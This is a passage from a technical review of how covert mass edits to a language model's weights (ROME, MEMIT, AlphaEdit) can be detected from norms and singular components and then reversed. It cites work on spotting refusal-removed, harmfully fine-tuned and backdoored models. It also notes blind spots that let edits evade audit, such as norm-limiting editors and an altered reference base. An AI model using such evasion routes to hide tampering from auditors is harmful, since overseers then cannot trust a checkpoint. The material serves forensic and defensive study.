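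Finding a collapsed copy then multiplies the odds of mass editing by 6.25/2, or about 3.1, which raises the probability from 2% to 6%. An examiner who forgot about the discarded models would use 40/2 = 20 instead and arrive at 29%. A working copy is also weak evidence against mass editing, since it lowers the probability only from 2% to 1.9%.

The weight pattern could be much stronger evidence, depending on how often it occurs in other models. Suppose that 60% of mass-edited copies have a short block of raised second MLP projections. If only 0.1% of other copies have one, finding it raises the probability of mass editing from 2% to 92%. If 1% of them do, the probability rises to 55%. Nobody seems to have measured this false-alarm rate. Multiplying the factors for collapse and norm growth as though they were independent would be a mistake, because norm growth probably contributes to collapse.

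### Blind spots

The norm ratio can miss a few edits, because they hardly change the norm. It can also miss thousands of edits made with stabilised editors, which limit norm growth or, like MOSE, prevent it altogether. Neither is a serious problem if the examiner has the exact base, since any edit that survives rounding changes the weights. A large MOSE edit, for example, would leave the norms constant but produce large difference matrices. These misses matter mainly when the base is uncertain or when later training has changed the whole model.

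Later training can also remove the edits themselves. In *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2025) tested 254 configurations. They edited models with MEMIT, AlphaEdit and MEND, fine-tuned them on unrelated tasks and retested the edits. The table shows MEMIT's success rates for 10,000 ZsRE facts, with fine-tuning on commonsense questions.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After LoRA | After full fine-tuning |
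|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-J | 96.6% | 66.5% | 89.4% |
| GPT2-XL | 62.6% | 20.3% | 63.4% |
| Llama-2-7B | 48.6% | 48.6% | 14.0% |

Many edits survived fine-tuning, but the kind of fine-tuning that did more damage varied by model. AlphaEdit's edits were generally more fragile than MEMIT's. *Retention analysis of edited knowledge after fine-tuning* (2025) also found that models lost edited facts more readily than facts from pre-training, and that ROME and MEMIT edits were retained least on several fine-tuning tasks.

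These studies measured the models' answers, and Cheng and colleagues also measured activations, but neither examined whether the marks in the weights survive. Edits can become less effective while their marks remain. When Cheng and colleagues made 100 AlphaEdit edits to Llama-2-7B and then fine-tuned only the unedited layers, the success rate fell from 96% to 72%. This training can't have changed the edited matrices, so their norms and difference matrices must have stayed the same. LoRA restricted to attention matrices also leaves the edited matrices unchanged.

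Full fine-tuning would also change the edited matrices, but it would need a very large update to undo heavy norm growth. If editing raised a matrix's norm tenfold and the fine-tuning update was 5% as large as the original matrix, then by the triangle inequality the final norm would be at least 9.95 times the original. A small edit could easily disappear among the changes that fine-tuning makes everywhere, although the edit's strongest components might still show up in the SVD.

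The comparison also depends on an unaltered base. Hurtado found that his audit failed when the declared reference had been altered, since the difference then no longer contains the change. Examiners should therefore get the base from its publisher and check it against the publisher's signed hash (a short fingerprint of the file), instead of relying on a copy the uploader recommends.

### Error rates from related problems

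Hurtado's audit is the closest measured equivalent, although it looks for refusal removal rather than MEMIT edits. He tested it on 57 public models with refusals removed and 37 harmless fine-tunes, merges and instruction-tuned models. One of its two signals is the average share of each difference matrix's squared norm that lies in the top component. With thresholds set on other model families, this signal alone detected 72% of the altered models and falsely flagged 11% of the harmless ones. At these rates, if 2% of the checkpoints on a hub had refusals removed, only about 12% of flagged checkpoints would be true cases. Adding the second signal, which is based on the model's activations, raised detection to 90% at the same false-alarm rate.

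Results for norms vary widely. In *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates*, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish models fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests from other fine-tuned models. They report the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen harmful model scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one (0.5 is chance). The norm of the update scored 0.64 to 0.74, and statistics of its singular values scored 0.63 to 0.68. But *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) reports that simple norm statistics perfectly separated LoRA updates with a hidden trigger from clean ones in one set of models. Norms also depend on the learning rate, the length of training and other settings, so a threshold that works for one set of models may fail on another.

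Bao and colleagues did much better, with AUROCs of 0.91 to 1.00, by comparing each update with reference updates they had trained for known purposes. An examiner could similarly make MEMIT edits to the claimed base and measure how closely the suspect's differences from the base resemble them. Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) offer some support for this idea in *One Mask to Rule Them All*. They found that ROME and MEMIT edits depend on a common subset of the edited weights, whichever fact is edited, and suggest that this could help with detection.

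A proper test of the MEMIT markers would need edited models that vary in number of facts, schedule and editor, along with unedited models that had been fine-tuned, merged or quantised. *Weight space Detection of Backdoors in LoRA Adapters* (2026) offers a useful design, with separate calibration and test sets for each of three model families. The test would also need many unedited models, because even if none of 100 triggered a false alarm, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as 3%. In the invented example above, that rate would leave the probability of mass editing at only about 29%.

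## Reading and undoing edits from the edited weights alone

An examiner without the base checkpoint can't compute how the weights changed, but can still look for signs of editing in the edited matrices. Youssef and colleagues tried to use the edited weights to detect that a model had been edited, identify the new answer and restore the old one. Most of their experiments used models with a single edited fact. They also tested how well the old answers could be restored after 1,000 edits, but not whether 1,000 edits are easier to detect than one.

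### The edit among the strongest components

A ROME update has rank one, so a strong enough update should appear among the top singular components of the edited matrix. Youssef and colleagues checked this for edits from ten relations. They computed the cosine between the output direction of the update and the output direction of each top component. These are the averages:

| Component | GPT2-XL | GPT-J | Llama-3-8B |
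|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.77 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.07 | 0.45 | 0.37 |
| 3 | 0.11 | 0.06 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.29 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.15 |

In GPT2-XL, the strongest component points in almost the same direction as the update. In Llama-3-8B, no single component matches the update well on average, and Youssef and colleagues conclude that several components together contain the edit. The averages would look similar, however, if each edit were mostly in one component whose place in the ordering varied from fact to fact. The standard deviations are large enough to allow this (the second component has an average of 0.37 and a standard deviation of 0.35). Under either explanation, an examiner who looked only at the first component would miss most edits to Llama-3-8B.

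### Two signs of editing

The first test measures how similar the rows of the edited matrix are. Youssef and colleagues write the matrix with one row for each entry of the key, so their rows are the columns of W in the notation used so far. A ROME update adds a multiple of the residual to each row. In the two GPT models, more than 80% of these multiples have the same sign, so most rows move in the same direction and become more similar. In Llama-3-8B, the signs are split about equally and the shifts cancel out.

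The table shows the average cosine between pairs of rows. The edited values are averages for each of 31 relations.

| Model | Unedited matrix | Edited matrix |
|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 0.00009 | 0.0055 to 0.0179 |
| GPT-J | 0.00019 | 0.0016 to 0.0053 |
| Llama-3-8B | About 0 | About 0 |

One edit raised the average similarity by a factor of 61 to 196 in GPT2-XL and 8 to 27 in GPT-J. The edited matrices also stood out from the unedited matrices in the model's other layers, so this test doesn't require the base model. The test fails completely on Llama-3-8B.

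The activation function may explain the difference. The GPT models use GELU, which turns negative inputs into small negative numbers, so many entries of a key share a sign. Llama-3-8B multiplies each entry by the output of another projection, which can reverse the entry's sign. This explanation is only plausible, because the multiples also depend on the inverse covariance. If it is right, the test would also fail on other models with this kind of MLP, including Mistral and Qwen2.5.

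The second test removes the strongest components of the matrix and checks whether the model's text changes. Youssef and colleagues had the model continue 100 Wikipedia passages by five tokens each, first with the full matrix and then with the top k components removed, for each k from 1 to 15. They then counted the distinct continuations. Across these 16 versions, GPT-J produced 1.37 distinct continuations per passage with an unedited matrix and 2.46 with an edited one. The difference was smaller for Llama-3-8B, which produced 1.36 unedited and 1.84 edited.

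An examiner without the base model wouldn't know the unedited count. They could run the same test on other layers for a rough reference, but layers may differ in how much they depend on their top components. Youssef and colleagues report average counts, from which an examiner can't work out how often a given threshold would be wrong.

They ran both tests only on single ROME edits. In the GPT models, row similarity should rise further as edits accumulate, because each edit makes most rows more alike, even if different edits push them in different directions. In Llama-3-8B, the equal division of signs gives no reason to expect the same rise. The number of continuations is harder to predict. Removing each of 15 strong components might change the text every time, but a collapsed model might keep repeating itself whichever component the examiner removes.

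### Reading the new answer

Youssef and colleagues also built EditScope to infer the new object from the edited matrix. It gives the model five meaningless tokens as input, inserts an edited matrix, and trains the unedited weights of one layer until the model outputs the object that the edit introduced. After training on 600 matrices with one ROME edit each, it produced the right object for 91% to 99% of new edits across four models. Accuracy was 87% or higher even for relations absent from the training set.

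Accuracy for single MEMIT edits was 91% on Qwen2.5-7B and 66% on Mistral-7B. It was below 3% for AlphaEdit, probably because AlphaEdit makes the new object less prominent in the weights.

EditScope depends on the original weights more than its description suggests. Each of its 600 training matrices is the original matrix plus one update, so an examiner without the original couldn't make the training set. If the updates mostly cancel, averaging the training matrices would nearly recover the original. An examiner could make the training edits on the suspect checkpoint instead, but then every training matrix would also contain the edits already in that checkpoint. EditScope also learns to output one object per matrix, so it has no obvious way to list the objects of 1,000 edits.

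### Undoing an edit by deleting components

To bring back the old answer, Youssef and colleagues replace the edited matrix with its bottom-rank approximation, which is the matrix without its k strongest components:

W_k = σ_{k+1}u_{k+1}v_{k+1}ᵀ + σ_{k+2}u_{k+2}v_{k+2}ᵀ + …

Removing the strongest components of the edited matrix takes no training and no knowledge of the edited fact, but it also deletes whatever the original matrix had in the same directions. For example, if an edit changes the diagonal matrix (4, 2, 1) to (4, 12, 1), removing the strongest component gives (4, 0, 1), which erases the original 2 along with the edit.

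The test used 310 facts, each edited alone with ROME. Reversal accuracy is how often the repaired model's next token matches the original model's. Editing accuracy is how often the repaired model still gives the new answer.

| Model | Reversal accuracy, k = 1 | Reversal accuracy, k = 15 | Editing accuracy, k = 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 87.1% | 93.9% | 1.0% |
| GPT-J | 32.3% | 78.7% | 2.3% |
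| Llama-3-8B | 5.5% | 80.0% | 6.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.9% | 62.6% | 24.5% |

Deleting one component was nearly enough to undo the edits in GPT2-XL, while Llama-3-8B needed many more deleted, as expected from the cosines. In every model, deletion removed the new answer more often than it restored the old one.

A matching next token doesn't always mean the model has recovered the fact. For the prompt "Malha, in", the original GPT-J continued with "the state of São" and the repaired model with "the north of the country". This counts as a success because both begin with "the". Reversal accuracy is therefore a better measure of whether the model behaves as it originally did than of whether it has recovered a particular fact.

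### From one MEMIT edit to a thousand

For MEMIT, Youssef and colleagues removed the same number of components from all the edited matrices at once. The table gives the best reversal accuracy they found, with the number of components removed from each matrix in brackets. A dash means they didn't report that combination.

| Model | One fact | 1,000 facts in one batch | 1,000 facts in ten rounds of 100 |
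|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | – | – | 81% (750) |
| GPT-J | – | 59% (105) | 59% (125) |
| Mistral-7B | 75% (54) | 67% (490) | – |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 55% (33) | 47% (1,065) | 49% (565) |

Editing 1,000 facts instead of one reduced reversal accuracy by about eight points on both Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B. The two schedules for writing 1,000 facts gave nearly the same accuracy on GPT-J and Qwen2.5-7B.

The number of components rose much more, by a factor of 9 on Mistral-7B and 17 to 32 on Qwen2.5-7B. These factors are uncertain because the published results for single edits stop at 60 components, while the search for 1,000 facts covered much larger numbers. On Qwen2.5-7B, accuracy for single edits also stayed between 45% and 55% from 19 components onward, so the exact best number is not very informative.

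The best number of components to remove is not a count of the edited facts. When the same 1,000 facts were edited in one batch, it ranged across three models from 105 for GPT-J to 1,065, although an update that holds 1,000 facts can have rank 1,000. Each further deletion weakens some remaining edits but also removes more of the original matrix, and the best number is where these two effects balance. Finding it requires the original model's answers, which an examiner without the base model doesn't have.

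Undoing an AlphaEdit edit takes the removal of hundreds of components even when only one fact was edited. The best accuracy for one fact was 81% on GPT2-XL, with 475 components removed, and 64% on Llama-3-8B, with 2,162 removed, more than half of that matrix's components. With 1,000 facts, accuracy was almost unchanged. Youssef and colleagues believe AlphaEdit's restriction on input directions keeps its edits out of the top components.

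It is tempting to conclude that more edits make editing easier to notice but harder to undo. Only the second half has been tested, and the effect was modest. *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage* offers a further comparison, because it deletes a fixed number of components (256 per matrix in GPT2-XL and 512 in Llama-3-8B) after both 100 and 1,000 MEMIT edits. These are the rates at which the next token then matched the original model's on reworded prompts:

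| Model and dataset | After 100 edits | After 1,000 edits |
|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL, CounterFact | 83% | 82% |
| GPT2-XL, ZsRE | 98% | 100% |
| Llama-3-8B, CounterFact | 61% | 63% |
| Llama-3-8B, ZsRE | 57% | 51% |

Ten times as many edits made almost no difference to this kind of reversal, except perhaps on Llama-3-8B with ZsRE.

The result for Llama-3-8B on CounterFact also bears on why models collapse. After 1,000 edits, the model's next token never matched the original model's on the tested prompts. Deleting the top 512 components raised the match rate to 63%. Much of the disruption must therefore have come from the strongest components. The test used only factual prompts, so it doesn't show whether the model's general abilities also recovered.

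### Can a model lose its strongest components safely?

Youssef and colleagues compared edited Llama-3-8B models before and after removing 15 components to undo a ROME edit. The repaired models did as well as the edited ones on six language tasks, and their scores varied less. This result seems to conflict with Zhang and colleagues' finding that the dominant singular directions support a model's general abilities.

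The two experiments differ greatly in scale. The 15 deleted components are 0.4% of the 4,096 in one matrix, and at least part of what they held was the edit itself. Zhang and colleagues found sharp losses when they disturbed the components that hold the top 20% of the energy (the sum of the singular values), as many as 820 components. For 15 components to hold even 5% of the energy, they would have to be about 14 times as strong as the average component. Zhang and colleagues also added random output, which can disrupt later layers, whereas deletion only removes output.

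The result for 15 components is therefore weak evidence about the effect of removing hundreds, as was done to undo 1,000 MEMIT edits. On Qwen2.5-7B, the best result for one batch came after removing the strongest 30% of the components in each edited matrix. These held at least 30% of the energy, more than the share that mattered in Zhang and colleagues' tests on Llama-3-8B. Some of that energy came from the edits, so the damage could be smaller than this comparison suggests. But Youssef and colleagues tested general ability only after removing 15 components from a single matrix.

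The results for MEND show that deleting even a few components can be harmful. Removing the top component from each edited matrix in GPT2-XL restored the original next token in 74% of cases. Removing the top three restored it in only 20%, although the new answer was already gone after the first was removed. The second and third components must have held something the model needed for these prompts.

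A useful control would be to delete the same number of components from the unedited model and test it on the facts and general tasks. This would separate the damage caused by deletion from any failure to remove the edits.

### Undoing only chosen edits

Deleting components undoes useful corrections along with harmful edits. The gated method in *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage* tries to reverse only chosen facts. It needs a list of the subjects and relations to reverse, but not the base or the other edits. It works in three steps:

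1. Take the strongest 256 or 512 components of each edited matrix.
2. Multiply every entry of their singular vectors by its own gate, a number between 0 and 1, then rescale each vector to its original length.
3. Train the gates until the model's answers about the chosen facts resemble those of a reference model, which is the edited model with all these components deleted.

A penalty discourages changes at tokens other than the last token of the subject's name. The rescaling preserves each component's strength, so only its direction changes, and a model repaired this way may keep its inflated norms.

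The table shows the results of reversing the edits to 50 CounterFact facts at once in models edited with MEMIT. For the chosen facts, it gives the agreement with the original model before and after the reversal. For the other edits, it gives the agreement with the edited model, which should stay high.

| Model | Number of edits | Chosen facts, before | Chosen facts, after | Other edits, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
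| GPT2-XL | 100 | 47% | 82% | 84% |
| GPT2-XL | 1,000 | 22% | 79% | 61% |
| Llama-3-8B | 100 | 21% | 59% | 55% |
| Llama-3-8B | 1,000 | 0% | 30% | 28% |

The accumulation of edits matters much more when undoing only chosen edits than when undoing all of them. On GPT2-XL, the method still reversed the chosen facts after 1,000 edits but disturbed more of the others. On Llama-3-8B, it did poorly at both reversing the chosen facts and preserving the others.

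These scores come from the same reworded prompts that the gates were trained on. On the original editing prompts, agreement for the chosen facts was 5% for Llama-3-8B after 1,000 edits. After 100 edits to the same model with ROME, a simpler editor, agreement was also lower on the original prompts (46%) than on the reworded ones (76%).

The paper interprets its results as evidence that, when there are not too many edits, each one occupies a small and fairly separate set of entries in the top singular vectors. Another explanation is that the gates act as a new edit that counteracts the old one. Each edited matrix in Llama-3-8B has about 9.4 million gates, which leaves a lot of freedom to match the answers to 50 facts.

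Using AlphaEdit to re-edit the chosen facts back towards the reference model's answers was simpler and worked about as well as gating. After 100 MEMIT edits to Llama-3-8B, both methods reversed 59% of the chosen CounterFact facts, but re-editing preserved more of the other edits (77%, compared with 55% for gating). On ZsRE, gating often preserved more. With Mistral-7B, for example, gating kept 85% of the other edits and re-editing kept 56%, while both restored nearly all of the chosen facts.

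Gating did little further harm to the general abilities of a MEMIT-edited Llama-3-8B, whose scores on six tasks stayed close to those before the repair. This doesn't show that the model could lose all 512 top components without harm, because gating keeps them in altered form.

### One mask for many edits

Holmov and colleagues undo edits by setting individual weights to zero. They trained one mask, a list of positions to zero in the edited matrix, to work for many different edits. The mask is trained to make the original object more probable than the new one, while limiting how many weights are zeroed and keeping the model's outputs close to the original model's.

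The experiments used 3,000 CounterFact edits for training and 1,700 others from the same ten relations for testing. For ROME, each edit had its own copy of the matrix. For MEMIT, 1,000 facts were written in one batch, and the mask was trained on just one of the edited layers, then tested on a different batch of 1,000. An edit counts as reversed if the original object is again more probable than the new one.

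| Editor and model | Weights removed from the layer | Training edits reversed | Test edits reversed | Test edits with original top token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, GPT2-XL | 10.0% | 83% | 82% | 77% |
| ROME, Llama-3.2-3B | 10.0% | 90% | 79% | 72% |
| ROME, Qwen2.5-7B | 15.3% | 87% | 68% | 66% |
| MEMIT, GPT2-XL | 4.5% | 82% | 74% | 78% |
| MEMIT, Llama-3.2-3B | 8.8% | 87% | 78% | 65% |
| MEMIT, Qwen2.5-7B | 7.9% | 88% | 70% | 60% |

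The mask reversed over 80% of training edits in every case, and at least 70% of test edits in every case except ROME on Qwen2.5-7B. This measure of reversal is easier to meet than restoring the original next token, since a collapsed model would pass about half the time. The last column uses a stricter measure, and the mask still works there on facts it was not trained on.

Holmov and colleagues conclude that ROME and MEMIT suppress the old fact without erasing it. In their account, the edited layer produces an unusually strong signal, and later attention modules give it too much weight. When they applied the mask during editing, the success rate fell from 98% to 38%, which suggests that the masked weights matter for making edits as well as keeping them.

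In MEMIT-edited models, the mask raised perplexity, a measure of how poorly a model predicts ordinary text, from 17.9 to 19.0 on GPT2-XL, from 10.8 to 12.5 on Llama-3.2-3B and from 7.66 to 7.74 on Qwen2.5-7B. Single ROME edits had raised GPT2-XL's average perplexity from 17.8 to 44.5, and the mask lowered it to 25.7.

Using a trained mask requires only the edited weights, but training it requires the original model's outputs and thousands of known edits. An examiner who has the exact base model could restore the original matrices instead. A mask would be more useful for a copy that someone had edited and then fine-tuned, because restoring the original matrices would also undo part of the fine-tuning.
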